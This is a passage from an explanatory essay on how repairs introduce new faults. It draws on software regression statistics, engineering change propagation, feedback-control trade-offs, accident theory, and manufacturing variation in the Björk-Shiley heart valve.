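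The 60 faulty fixes produced 100 chains, but many of the chains overlap, and together they contain only 133 faults. Twenty-four of the chains include faults from a single cluster of 14 in the code that manages power and hardware settings. Ninety-five chains contain two faults and five contain three, so the second fix usually introduced no further fault.

Xiao and colleagues compared repair times in only one Linux version, where faults on chains took about 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated regressions. The faulty fixes may not have caused all of that delay. The first fault took the longest to fix in 71 per cent of chains, which suggests that some faults are hard to fix, and that these are both slower to repair and more likely to be repaired badly.

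New faults can also take a long time to appear. In 13 per cent of the chains, the last fault appeared at least four major versions after the first, and Linux developers release a version about every 80 days. Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) used a log of 90,760 fixes in which developers had recorded the change that caused the fault. Across 53 releases, only 42 per cent of the fixes made after release came within the first 200 days, so a study that stopped then would have missed more than half of them.

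### The 7 per cent estimate

Programmers often quote Capers Jones, an American software consultant, who wrote that roughly 7 per cent of repairs contain a new defect. He added that the rate had exceeded 20 per cent in very complex, badly structured programs. His *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* also gives 7 per cent as the US average.

The basis for the 7 per cent figure is hard to find. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, assumes 7 per cent in one worked example and 3.5 per cent in another, where the developers use better methods. The same article has a table of averages from more than 13,000 projects, but the table doesn't match the 7 per cent. It lists 5.00 defects per function point (a unit of program size), of which 0.40 were introduced by repairs. That is 8 per cent of repairs if developers repaired all 5.00 defects, and more if they repaired fewer.

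The first worked example also contains an arithmetic mistake. Testers find 1,900 of 5,000 defects, and the repairs introduce 133 new ones, which should leave 3,233. Jones gives 2,967, which is what remains if the 133 are subtracted instead of added.

DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* reports that Jones showed a table of US averages in talks from 2000 to 2013 without changing a single number, although his slides presented it as the current state of the art. According to DevelopSense, in 2002 he listed about 12,000 projects as his source and said he was adding about 75 a month. Jones himself called this kind of data "clearly biased", because very few companies track defects precisely enough.

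Seven per cent may still be roughly right, since it falls among the rates other researchers have measured. But nobody outside Jones's company can check it, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. Another figure, one new defect for every eight fixes, has even less support. Someone on a mailing list for safety engineers remembered hearing it and asked for a source. Derek Jones (2020), in *Request for links to papers about software defect densities*, replied that the probability depends on how complicated the fix is, and that predictions are probably worthless without information about how people use the software.

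### Medical recalls and physical products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures (*General Principles of Software Validation*, 2002). In 192 of these (79 per cent), the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after the device first went on sale.

This percentage is the share of failures that changes caused. The share of changes that caused a failure is unknown because the FDA doesn't report how many changes manufacturers made. If they made 2,000, nearly one in ten led to a recall, but if they made 200,000, only about one in a thousand did. The FDA also counted changes of every kind, so some of the 192 may have come from new features instead of fixes. The figure is still a good reason to test changed software carefully, since most of the software faults that led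 to recalls were not in the original version.

Comparable figures for physical products are scarce, partly because manufacturers rarely publish their records of design changes. For *How Companies Learn from Design Flaws*, Gries, Gericke and Blessing (2005) sent 1,000 German manufacturers of machinery, vehicles, instruments and similar products a questionnaire about the most severe design flaw in one product already on the market. Of the 171 companies that answered the relevant question, 135 (79 per cent) had corrected the flaw and had put the solution into the product or planned to.

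That rate measures how many flaws were corrected, and it includes some corrections that were only planned. The survey had no question about whether the solution worked or caused another problem. Only 17.6 per cent of those surveyed responded, and Gries and colleagues suspect that designers who had dealt with their flaw successfully were more willing to reply. Companies reported more success with flaws that involved software and electronics as well as mechanics (92 per cent) than with mainly mechanical ones (76 per cent), but these figures don't measure side effects either.

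### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

To count faulty fixes, researchers have to work out which change caused each fault. Developers sometimes record this, as in the Linux log. Otherwise, researchers often use an automatic method introduced in *When do changes induce fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005). It takes the lines that a fix altered or deleted, finds the most recent earlier change to those lines and treats that change as the cause of the fault.

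Looking up the last change to the lines that a fix altered often fails to identify the change that caused the fault. A fix that only adds lines leaves nothing to look up, so Li and Paxson had to ignore 22.8 per cent of the fixes they studied when they estimated the age of security holes. Debian's weak keys came from the removal of a line, and a programmer may repair that sort of fault just by adding code. In other cases the last change to a line was harmless, and an older one caused the fault.

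Some faults were not introduced by any change to the program's own code. The search program ElasticSearch could download add-ons from the website GitHub until GitHub changed its interface, about seven months after ElasticSearch's developers had written the download code. The automatic method would pick out the change that added this code, although the code was correct when it was written. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues describe this case in *How Bugs Are Born*. They traced 116 faults in two programs by hand and then tested four versions of the method on them. At most 63 per cent of the results were true positives.

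Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues also report F-scores between 0.44 and 0.77. The F-score combines precision P, the share of the changes picked out that really caused a fault, with recall R, the share of the real causes that the method finds:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A rate can still be accurate despite errors of this size. The number of changes flagged equals the true number of fault-introducing changes times R/P, where R is recall and P is precision. If both are 0.6, the total is correct even though 40 per cent of the flagged changes introduced no fault. But if R is 0.8 and P is 0.5, the total is 60 per cent too high, and the F-score of 0.62 doesn't show this.

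The records are also incomplete. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) cites earlier research in which severe faults were less likely than minor ones to be linked to the code that fixed them. Rates calculated from linked records may therefore be least informative about severe faults.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Incorrect fixes, including incomplete ones | Sampled fixes to four operating systems | At least 14.8 to 24.4% |
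| Li and Paxson | Fixes that introduced an error | Security fixes | About 5% |
| Li and Paxson | Incomplete fixes | Security fixes | About 7% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Fixes that caused another reported regression | Fixes for Linux regressions | 3.9% |
| Jones | Repairs with a new defect | All repairs | 7%, basis unclear |
| FDA | Recalls caused by a later change of any kind | Software-related recalls | 79% |
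| Gries and colleagues | Flaws corrected, or soon to be | Answers from manufacturers | 79% |

The two figures of 79 per cent are unrelated, and neither is a rate of faulty fixes. The other rows are more comparable, but their rates still depend heavily on what counts as a faulty fix. Of the 50 cases Li and Paxson sampled, 39 had an incomplete fix, a new error or both, which works out at about 11 per cent of security fixes. Counting only the new errors gives 5 per cent.

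The most relevant rates for new faults alone are 3.9 per cent, from Linux regressions, and 5 per cent, from security fixes. Both are probably too low. Yin and colleagues' figures are too high for this purpose because they include incomplete fixes. A reasonable estimate is that between one in 25 and one in six fixes to large open-source programs introduces a new fault, with a higher rate in concurrent code. There is no good basis for a similar estimate for physical products.

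### How many extra fixes does this cause?

Suppose each fix adds r new faults on average. Fixing N faults then adds rN new ones, fixing those adds r²N more, and so on. As long as r is below 1, the total number of fixes is

N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

If r is the fraction of fixes that introduce a new fault, repairing 100 faults takes about 108 fixes when r = 0.07, 125 when r = 0.2, and 200 when r = 0.5. When r = 1, every fix creates another fault, so the repairs never end.

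Incomplete fixes also add work. If a share i of fixes leaves a fault that must be fixed again, the total number of fixes becomes N / (1 − r − i). With Li and Paxson's estimates of r = 0.05 and i = 0.07, 100 faults need about 114 fixes.

The formula assumes that repairing a faulty fix is no riskier than repairing anything else. The Linux chains give this some support, because five of the 100 went on to a third fault, close to the overall rate of 3.9 per cent. However, five is a small number, and the chains overlap. The formula also assumes that someone eventually finds every new fault.

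### When do the fixes still help?

Counting faults gives equal weight to a fault that causes a failure every day and one that causes a failure every ten years. Engineers who develop machines by testing them and fixing what breaks use reliability-growth models, which are based on failure rates instead. Many of these models include a *fix effectiveness factor*, the share of a fault's failures that a fix prevents. With a factor of 0.7, three in ten of those failures still happen.

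Suppose a prototype fails 0.010 times an hour, or once every 100 hours. Engineers address the faults behind 0.006 of this and leave the other 0.004 alone. If their fixes are 70 per cent effective, the new failure rate is

0.004 + (1 − 0.7) × 0.006 = 0.0058

The machine now fails about once every 172 hours. The fixes have removed 0.0042 failures an hour, so they still help unless the new faults they introduce add more than that.

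If the 0.006 failures an hour came from 12 equally frequent faults, each fault caused 0.0005 failures an hour. With r = 0.07, the 12 fixes introduce 0.84 new faults on average. To cancel the improvement, each new fault would have to cause 0.0042 / 0.84 = 0.005 failures an hour, ten times as many as an old one. With r = 0.2, it would have to cause 3.5 times as many. Engineers can therefore introduce new faults regularly and still make a machine much more reliable.

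Fixes can add more failures than they prevent once a product has only rare faults left. Suppose each remaining fault causes one failure in a million hours, while a typical new fault causes one in 10,000 hours because nobody has had time to find it. With the same 70 per cent effectiveness and r = 0.07, each fix prevents 0.7 failures per million hours and adds an average of 7. Leaving a rare fault alone may then be safer, unless its failures do far more harm than those of a new fault would.

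Engineers often have to estimate the effectiveness factor by judgement, because a short test can't establish it. In 1,000 hours the prototype should fail about ten times before the fixes and about six times after them. But even if the fixes had achieved nothing, there would be a 13 per cent chance of six failures or fewer.

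## How does a fix create a new failure, and is it avoidable?

A fix creates a new failure when it changes something that the rest of the system relied on and nobody notices in time. Engineers can often predict the effect with a simple calculation or test, but only if they think to check for it. Theorists disagree about whether the most complicated systems will always contain some effects that nobody thinks to check for.

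### Six mechanisms

Parts depend on one another, so a change to one can force a change to another. Engineers call this change propagation. In some diesel engines the oil filter sits beside the starter motor, so fitting a bigger filter to cope with harsh conditions may force a change to the starter motor, even though the two parts do unrelated jobs (Ariyo, Eckert and Clarkson, 2007, *Prioritising Engineering Change Propagation Risk Estimates*). Parts that never touch can also affect each other through something they share. A change to a car's defroster may overload the electrical system, so the car needs a different alternator. Ariyo and colleagues think engineers overlook shared links like this more easily than direct ones.

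A part may also do a job that nobody has written down. *Predictability of Change in Engineering* (Eckert, Clarkson and Earl, 2005) describes a diesel engine company that tried to replace a metal temperature sensor with a cheaper plastic one. The metal sensor had also earthed a neighbouring component, and the engineers remembered this only when the prototype engine failed. The company wanted to save money, not correct a fault, but a correction can go wrong in the same way. Debian's maintainer removed a line of code without knowing that it fed the seed into the random number pool.

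Companies also forget their own decisions. *Comparison of Engineering Change Cause Analysis in Literature and Industrial Practice* (Chucholowski, Langer and colleagues, 2013) describes a company that redesigned a part to make it cheaper and found that the prototype wasn't stiff enough. The company had tried and rejected the same change before. Afterwards, it made one engineer responsible for knowing each part's history.

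Some fixes move margin from one place to another. The 6 mm bracket gained strength at the bend, but its extra weight used up the panel's spare 50 newtons. Designers also use up margins gradually over many versions of a product, as happened with the EH101, a military and rescue helicopter built by the British company Westland. Eckert and colleagues found that Westland's designers didn't record margins in their drawings or computer models, so they had to remember them and tell one another about changes. Eckert, Earl and colleagues (2013), in *Components Margins through the Product Lifecycle*, add that better analysis has let companies trim excess margin. Their products become cheaper and perform better, but are less able to absorb a change. A fix that is harmless on an old, heavy design may therefore be harmful on a newer, lighter one. Differences between units built to the same design can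 also use up margin.

Removing a workaround or safeguard can expose an older fault that it was hiding. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine of the 1980s, used software derived from an earlier model, the Therac-20, but lacked that model's separate hardware interlocks. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a software fault in both machines that only blew fuses on the Therac-20 but gave patients massive overdoses on the Therac-25, some of them fatal. The designers had dropped the interlocks because they trusted the software, not to correct a fault, but an engineer who removes a safeguard because it keeps tripping takes the same risk.

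Changes that are harmless alone can cause problems together. One customer's version of the EH101 helicopter needed a troop seat inside the fuselage and a large sensor outside it. The fuselage could have carried the extra weight of either, but not of both. Westland had to reinforce it, which took up space inside and upset the helicopter's balance, so engineers had to move other parts and reroute the cables and pipes leading to them. Different teams were responsible for the seat and the sensor, and each had assessed only its own change. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten changes make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

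Finally, people can adapt to a fix by taking more risks. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) compared taxis with and without anti-lock brakes at a company in Munich. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers took sharper turns and got into more conflicts with other traffic. However, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, and found no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers feel better brakes every time they stop, whereas a belt doesn't change how the car handles.

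### Predicting where a change will spread

Westland partly redesigned the EH101 for each new customer and asked researchers at Cambridge for a tool to manage the changes. Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Change prediction for an EH101 helicopter* explains that military helicopters are awkward to change because a company often makes fewer than 30 copies of a subsystem but has to support them for 30 years. The researchers interviewed staff, ran group exercises and collected examples of past redesigns. They learned that even the deputy chief engineers, who had the best overview, understood only 50 to 70 per cent of a helicopter in detail. Ariyo and colleagues report that in one project an unexpected change to just the wheels cost £50,000.

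Clarkson, Simons and Eckert (2001), in *Predicting change propagation in complex design*, used the study to develop what is now the change prediction method. Engineers first divide the product into a manageable number of parts, 19 for the helicopter. For each pair of parts, they estimate two numbers between 0 and 1. The *likelihood* is the chance that a change to one part forces a redesign of the other. The *impact* is the share of the other part's design work that would need redoing. They estimate each direction separately because a change may spread only one way. For example, a heavier pump may need a stronger bracket, but not the reverse. A computer then combines these estimates into an overall figure that includes changes passed on through other parts.

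Suppose a change to part A has a 0.1 chance of directly affecting part C. It also has a 0.5 chance of affecting part B, and a change to B has a 0.4 chance of affecting C. The chance that the change reaches C through B is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. C escapes only if the change reaches it by neither route, so if the routes are independent, the chance that C is affected is

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28

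Looking only at the direct link would have given 0.1, little more than a third of this figure. Adding the two routes would have given 0.3, which is too high because it double-counts cases where the change arrives by both. If the routes aren't independent, the answer can range from 0.2, when the direct effect occurs only in cases where the indirect one does, to 0.3, when the two never occur together.

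To include impact, the method multiplies each route's likelihood by the impact of its last step. If a change arriving directly from A would mean redoing half of C's design, and one arriving through B would mean redoing 80 per cent, the combined risk is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.84 ≈ 0.20

The original method has no separate term for margin. Brahma, Wynn and Isaksson (2026), in *Change Propagation Analysis Considering Design Margins*, add one by estimating the chance that an incoming change exceeds what a part can absorb. If B absorbs half of the changes that reach it, the chance that a change reaches C through B drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the total chance that C is affected drops from 0.28 to 0.19. They tested this on a hairdryer, with invented figures for margins and costs. The power supply was the most likely source of future changes, but extra margin in the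 fan reduced the overall risk about six times as much for the same cost. Engineers who want to contain future fixes therefore can't assume that the part that changes most often is the best place to add margin.

The number of routes grows very quickly. Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Heuristics for Change Prediction*, calculated that a diesel engine model with 41 parts and 254 direct links has about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible routes, and nearly two million even when a change is limited to six steps. They note that the likelihoods in the model are experts' guesses, and that people are bad at estimating probabilities. They report that the model's predictions clearly matched both past changes and the expectations of experienced designers. The match with past changes is better evidence, because experienced designers supplied the likelihoods. According to Cambridge Advanced Modeller's *Using CPM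 for risk prediction*, few if any tools of this kind have been evaluated quantitatively.

The predictions may also be too broad to act on. For a modelled change to the helicopter's weapons and defensive system, the top three risk categories included 12 of the 18 other systems, which is too many for engineers to examine in detail for every change.

A more basic limitation is that the method can include only links that someone remembers. The engineers who forgot that a metal sensor earthed its neighbour would have left that link out. Developers of AI models are worse off, because nobody can list which of a model's behaviours depend on which others. The method also predicts redesign work rather than failures, which come from effects that engineers miss. If engineers notice that a bigger oil filter requires moving the starter motor, they do the extra work and avoid a failure.

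Engineers often notice such effects late. Giffin, de Weck and colleagues (2009), in *Change propagation analysis in complex technical systems*, examined 41,500 change requests made over eight years during the design of a complex sensor system. Engineers carried out only about half of them. Change activity peaked late in the programme because engineers found problems when they combined and tested the subsystems. This suggests that they had not foreseen many of the links between subsystems, but found some of them by testing the whole system before customers encountered them.

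### Bode's integral

In feedback control, unlike in most redesigns, engineers can prove that an improvement in one place must make something worse elsewhere. A car's cruise control, for example, keeps the car's speed steady by measuring it and adjusting the engine. Long hills disturb the speed slowly, while gusts of wind disturb it quickly. Engineers measure how fast a disturbance varies by its frequency ω, in radians per second. One radian per second is a full cycle about every six seconds.

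The *sensitivity* |S| at a given frequency is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. If |S| is 0.1, feedback cuts the error tenfold. If |S| is 10, feedback makes it ten times larger, as can happen when the controller reacts too late and pushes the wrong way. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, showed in *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (1945) that under certain conditions

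∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

ln|S| is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. On a graph of ln|S| against frequency, the area below zero must therefore equal the area above it.

Suppose an engineer cuts sensitivity tenfold at all frequencies from 0 to 1 rad/s. Since ln 0.1 is −2.303, the graph of log sensitivity has an area of 2.303 below zero, and an equal area has to appear above zero at higher frequencies. If the engineer can spread that area evenly from 1 to 10 rad/s, its height is 2.303 / 9 = 0.256, and the feedback amplifies disturbances there by a factor of e^0.256 = 1.29. If the area has to fit between 1 and 2 rad/s, the factor is e^2.303 = 10. The available range is limited because motors and sensors can't respond usefully to very fast signals.

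The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the response. The system must be stable, so that disturbances die away, both with the feedback working and with it disconnected. The disconnected system, called the open loop, must also have at least two more poles than zeros. Poles are the values at which the formula for the loop's response becomes infinite, and zeros are the values at which it becomes zero. With at least two extra poles, the response to very fast signals shrinks at least as quickly as 1/ω², where ω is the signal's frequency. Real machines generally meet this condition because every motor and sensor adds some lag.

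Feedback can reduce sensitivity at every frequency if the open loop has only one more pole than zeros. An unstable open loop makes the trade-off worse, because each unstable pole adds π times its real part to the required total, which is otherwise zero. With one such pole at 1 rad/s, the area above zero in the example would have to be 2.303 + 3.142 = 5.445, and the amplification from 1 to 10 rad/s would be 1.83 instead of 1.29. In *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the control engineer Gunter Stein compared the designer's job to shovelling dirt, which can be moved but not made to disappear.

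Even when the theorem holds, the fix can be well worth making, because the theorem conserves an area on a graph rather than the harm users suffer. If slow disturbances cause errors of 10 units and faster ones cause errors of 1 unit, the change in the first example reduces the slow errors to 1 and increases the fast ones to 1.29.

For most redesigns the theorem is only an analogy, because they don't retune a feedback loop and have no conserved quantity like the theorem's area. Debian's maintainer could have removed only the harmless line, which would have stopped most or all of the warnings and kept the keys safe. The Shuttle's new booster joint added weight and cost money, but its designers didn't have to make another part of the Shuttle equally dangerous.

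### Highly optimized tolerance

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), physicist Jean Carlson and control theorist John Doyle argue that systems designed to perform well despite expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones and to small design flaws. Their main example is a simulated forest in which a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. A planner can leave gaps as firebreaks, but each gap means less timber. If most sparks land in one corner, the best plan puts most of the firebreaks there. The planned forest then yields far more timber than a random one, but it burns badly if the sparks start landing elsewhere.

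In a simplified version, a planner has 4 km of firebreak to divide between the northern and southern halves of a forest, and 90% of fires start in the north. A fire in a half with r km of firebreak burns 12 / r hectares. The plan that minimizes the average area burned per fire puts 3 km in the north and 1 km in the south, so northern fires burn 4 hectares and southern fires burn 12.

| Firebreaks, north and south | Average loss if 9 in 10 fires start in the north | Average loss if 9 in 10 start in the south |
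|---|---|---|
| 2 km and 2 km | 6 hectares | 6 hectares |
| 3 km and 1 km | 4.8 hectares | 11.2 hectares |

The optimised plan cuts losses by a fifth if the planner is right about where fires start, but nearly doubles them if the pattern reverses. If the planner responds to a bad fire in the south by moving 1 km of firebreak there from the north, southern fires shrink from 12 to 6 hectares, but northern fires, which are nine times as common, grow from 4 to 6. Building an extra kilometre in the south instead would shrink southern fires by the same amount without making northern ones worse. A fix has to weaken something else only if no resources can be added and the design already uses the existing ones as well as possible.

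Real designs are rarely so perfectly optimised, and optimisation doesn't always produce this much fragility. Newman, Girvan and Farmer changed the forest planner's goal in *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (2002) so that very large fires counted more than in proportion to the timber they destroyed. Disastrous fires then became much rarer, so the fragility depends partly on what designers choose to optimise. Carlson and Doyle's model still helps explain Eckert, Earl and colleagues' observation that lean products cope badly with change, but it doesn't predict how often a fix will cause a failure.

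### The dispute over inevitability

If one fix in 20 introduces a new fault, roughly the rate for security fixes, a project that makes 100 independent fixes has a 99.4 per cent chance of introducing at least one. New faults are therefore almost inevitable over many fixes, but no particular fix has to introduce one, and the system doesn't necessarily end up less safe. The dispute is mainly about whether people can keep such faults from causing disasters.

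Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that new failures can't be avoided in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators can't see or predict, and in which one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Safety devices may make matters worse because they add parts and interactions. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The plant's owner had installed a light in the control room after an earlier incident with the same valve. The light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close.

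The example supports Perrow's point that a fix can mislead people, but this failure was avoidable, because the owner could have installed an indicator that measured the valve's actual position. Perrow's theory is also hard to test. Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that it lacks clear criteria for how complex or tightly linked a system is, and that almost any system can look complex after an accident. Most of the corrections that went wrong in the earlier cases can be explained without such a theory. At Flixborough, for example, nobody did the one-line calculation of the sideways force on a bent pipe.

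*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes three ways a backup can fail to make a system safer. A single cause can disable both the main unit and its backup. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. They may also run a system harder because the backup makes them feel safe. Sagan's earlier book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a B-52 bomber that the US Air Force kept flying near a radar station in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the station meant an attack. In 1968 the plane crashed near the station with four nuclear bombs on board. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the station, the backup plane would have caused the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

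If one unit fails with probability 0.01 and a backup fails independently with the same probability, both fail with probability 0.0001. But if 5 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is about 0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0006, six times as high. A third unit only reduces this to about 0.0005, so it does more harm than good if it adds even a 0.0002 chance of breaking the whole system. The first backup still made total failure about 17 times less likely. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to look for shared causes and to be wary of adding more and more backups, but not to leave out the first one. Boeing's correction of MCAS, for example, relied on comparing two sensors instead of using only one.

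Richard Cook, a physician who studied medical accidents, claimed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that change introduces new forms of failure, and that changes meant to prevent frequent, minor failures may create rare, catastrophic ones. Debian's fix fits this pattern, as it replaced harmless warnings with guessable keys. But Cook's short essay has no data on how often this happens, and the Shuttle's new booster joint is a counterexample.

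Cook's claim is hard to refute for any one fix. Suppose a fix prevents 100 failures a year that cost 1,000 dollars each, but creates a catastrophe that costs 10 million dollars. The fix does more harm than good if the catastrophe happens more than once a century on average. If it happens once every 50 years on average, the fix is clearly bad, but there is an 82 per cent chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen in the first ten years, in which case users would probably praise the fix throughout.

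Henry Petroski, a civil engineer, was more hopeful. In *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) he argued that engineers learn more from failures than from successes, because a failure reveals which assumption was wrong. In 1940 the wind twisted the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge apart, four months after it opened. Its shallow deck had solid sides that caught the wind. Engineers gave the replacement bridge a deep, open framework and tested models of it in a wind tunnel. The new bridge has carried traffic since 1950.

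Petroski also thought that the lessons fade. As a type of bridge succeeds, designers make it longer and lighter until they meet an effect that hadn't mattered before. In *Design Paradigms* (1994) he discussed Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker's observation that major bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940. Four failures are too few to establish a cycle, especially since someone had to choose which ones counted as major. The argument that success leads designers to go too far is stronger than the evidence for a cycle, and it agrees with what happened to the EH101's margins. But learning from failure depends on people recognising the cause and building something similar again, and it helps little if the first failure is catastrophic.

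Another hopeful group, the high-reliability researchers, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews trained constantly, watched each other's work and reported their mistakes. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing that looked unsafe. These habits could also help people catch a bad fix early, because anyone who notices a new part behaving oddly is expected to say so.

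These researchers chose organisations with good records, so they can't tell whether the same habits were just as common in organisations that had disasters. An aircraft carrier can also suspend flying when something looks wrong, whereas a chemical plant may be dangerous even while operators are shutting it down. Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons and found many close calls, despite strict discipline and a very high priority on safety. He thought this favoured Perrow. But none led to an accidental nuclear explosion, so the high-reliability researchers could also claim some support.

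Ordinary engineering projects provide more direct evidence on avoidability. Chucholowski and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which errors caused 56 per cent of engineering changes, and 39 per cent of those changes were avoidable. By that estimate, better methods would have prevented many of the errors, but not most. The figures cover errors of every kind, not only those introduced by a fix, and hindsight can make an error look more avoidable than it was.

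Ariyo, Eckert and Clarkson (2006), in *Unpleasant surprises in the design of complex products*, found three conditions under which changes tend to spread: too little margin between connected parts, a change that intrudes on a design constraint, and poor tools or procedures for managing changes. Companies can address all three, for instance by recording margins and checking each new proposal against them. At Westland, this would have shown that the seat and the sensor relied on the same margin. Eckert, Clarkson and Earl thought it too simple to say that better coordination would have prevented the problem. Westland had allowed too little margin in the fuselage years earlier, when nobody knew what future customers would ask for.

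Airline safety is the best evidence against the view that fixes usually do more harm than good. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torres, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Aircraft are complicated, and regulators order corrections to them all the time, so such an improvement would be very hard to explain if that view were right. The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from fixes, because pilot training, navigation and weather forecasting also got better over the same decades. They also don't refute Perrow, who placed flying among the risky technologies that people could tolerate and improve. He argued for giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, because a single failure could do too much damage to be an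 acceptable way to learn.

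## How can manufacturing variation defeat a redesign?

A factory never makes two units exactly alike. If some units come out weaker than designed, a redesign can pass every test on its prototypes and still fail in service, even when engineers have foreseen its effects on every other part. This happened to a replacement heart valve in the 1980s and to the batteries that Samsung put into replacement phones in 2016.

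### The stress-strength model

In the *stress-strength model*, a unit fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Both vary, because one unit has a better weld than another and one user is rougher than another. If strength and load are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the margin between them does too, with

mean margin = mean strength − mean load

standard deviation of margin = √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

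Here σ_S and σ_L are the standard deviations of strength and load, which measure how widely each scatters around its mean. The chance of failure is the chance that the margin falls below zero.

Suppose a part has a mean strength of 140 and meets a mean load of 100, with standard deviations of 8 and 6. The margin, which is strength minus load, has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. A unit fails when its margin is below zero, which is four standard deviations below the mean, so about 3 units in 100,000 fail.

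Engineers then raise the mean strength to 144, but the new part is harder to make consistently, and the standard deviation of its strength doubles to 16. The margin's standard deviation rises to √(256 + 36) = 17.1, so a margin of zero is now only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean.

| Design | Mean margin | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of margin | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
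| Original | 40 | 8 | 10 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Redesign as intended | 44 | 8 | 10 | 5 in 1,000,000 |
| Redesign as built | 44 | 16 | 17.1 | 5 in 1,000 |

The average part is stronger than before, but about 160 times as many parts fail. With this much scatter, the mean margin would have to be 68 to restore the original failure rate.

A test of 30 prototypes would probably miss the problem. Each has a 0.995 chance of surviving, so the chance that all 30 survive is 0.995³⁰, or 86 per cent. Engineers would learn more by loading each prototype until it broke. Thirty measured strengths typically give the standard deviation to within about 13 per cent, which is easily enough to show that it has doubled if the prototypes vary as much as the factory's units will.

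The model is least reliable at the far end of the bell curve, where the failures are and where engineers have the least data. Suppose the redesigned parts come out as intended, except that in one week out of 50 a badly set machine makes every part 30 points weaker. About 8 per cent of that week's parts fail, or about 160 in every 100,000 parts overall. But the overall standard deviation of strength rises only from 8 to 9, and an engineer who put 9 into the formula would expect only 3 failures in 100,000.

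### The Björk-Shiley heart valve

The Swedish surgeon Viking Björk and the American engineer Donald Shiley introduced their artificial heart valve in 1969. The blood's pressure tilts its disc open and shut inside a metal ring, and a metal strut on each side keeps the disc in place. The valve worked well, but blood stagnated where the edge of the open disc touched the ring, which caused clots to form. *Thrombotic obstruction of the Björk-Shiley valve* (1984) reports that surgeons in Glasgow followed 807 patients and found 19 valves blocked by clots, or 0.46 for every 100 patients per year. Clots can also break away and cause strokes.

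In the mid-1970s Björk changed the disc so that one face bulged and the other was hollow, which gave the new model its name, convexo-concave. The disc also slid about 2 mm downstream as it opened, so that blood could wash past both sides. Sources give different purposes for the change, though better flow would serve both. Testing Treatments' *Mechanical heart valves* describes it as an attempt to prevent clots, whereas Matsuda and Koyama (2026), in *Revision aortic valve replacement with a Perceval sutureless valve*, say it was meant to reduce the pressure lost across the valve.

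The inlet strut was part of the ring, but the outlet strut was a loop of wire whose two legs were welded to the ring by workers at Shiley's company in California. Each time the valve closed, the disc pushed against this loop and bent it slightly. A heart that beats 70 times a minute closes the valve about 37 million times a year, and repeated bending can crack metal even when no single push comes close to breaking it. One leg of the strut broke first, and the other often lasted for months more. When the second leg broke, the disc escaped and blood flowed freely in both directions. Both the company and federal investigators estimated that more than half of the patients whose valves failed this way died (Los Angeles Times, *Irvine Firm, FDA Assailed Over Faulty Heart Valves*).

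*Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve* (Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2005) lists 633 reported fractures among 86,000 valves by December 2003, or 0.7 per cent. The true number is probably higher, because doctors can mistake a fracture for a heart attack and rarely perform autopsies.

Most of these valves opened to 60 degrees, but Shiley also developed a version that opened to 70. The FDA never approved it for American patients but allowed the company to export it from 1980. Shiley had sold about 4,000 abroad by January 1983, when the FDA suspended the export licence because struts were breaking. By 1990 the company had reported 94 fractures in this version, more than 2 per cent of the valves sold, and 70 deaths.

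### Bad welds or a weak design?

The date of the weld made a large difference to valves of the same design. The FDA's *Important Information on Shiley C-C Valve Fractures* (1992), a letter to doctors, gave these risks for large 60-degree valves in the mitral position, between the two chambers on the left side of the heart:

| Date of weld | Fractures per 10,000 valves a year |
|---|---|
| Before February 1981 | 25 |
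| February 1981 to June 1982 | 109 |
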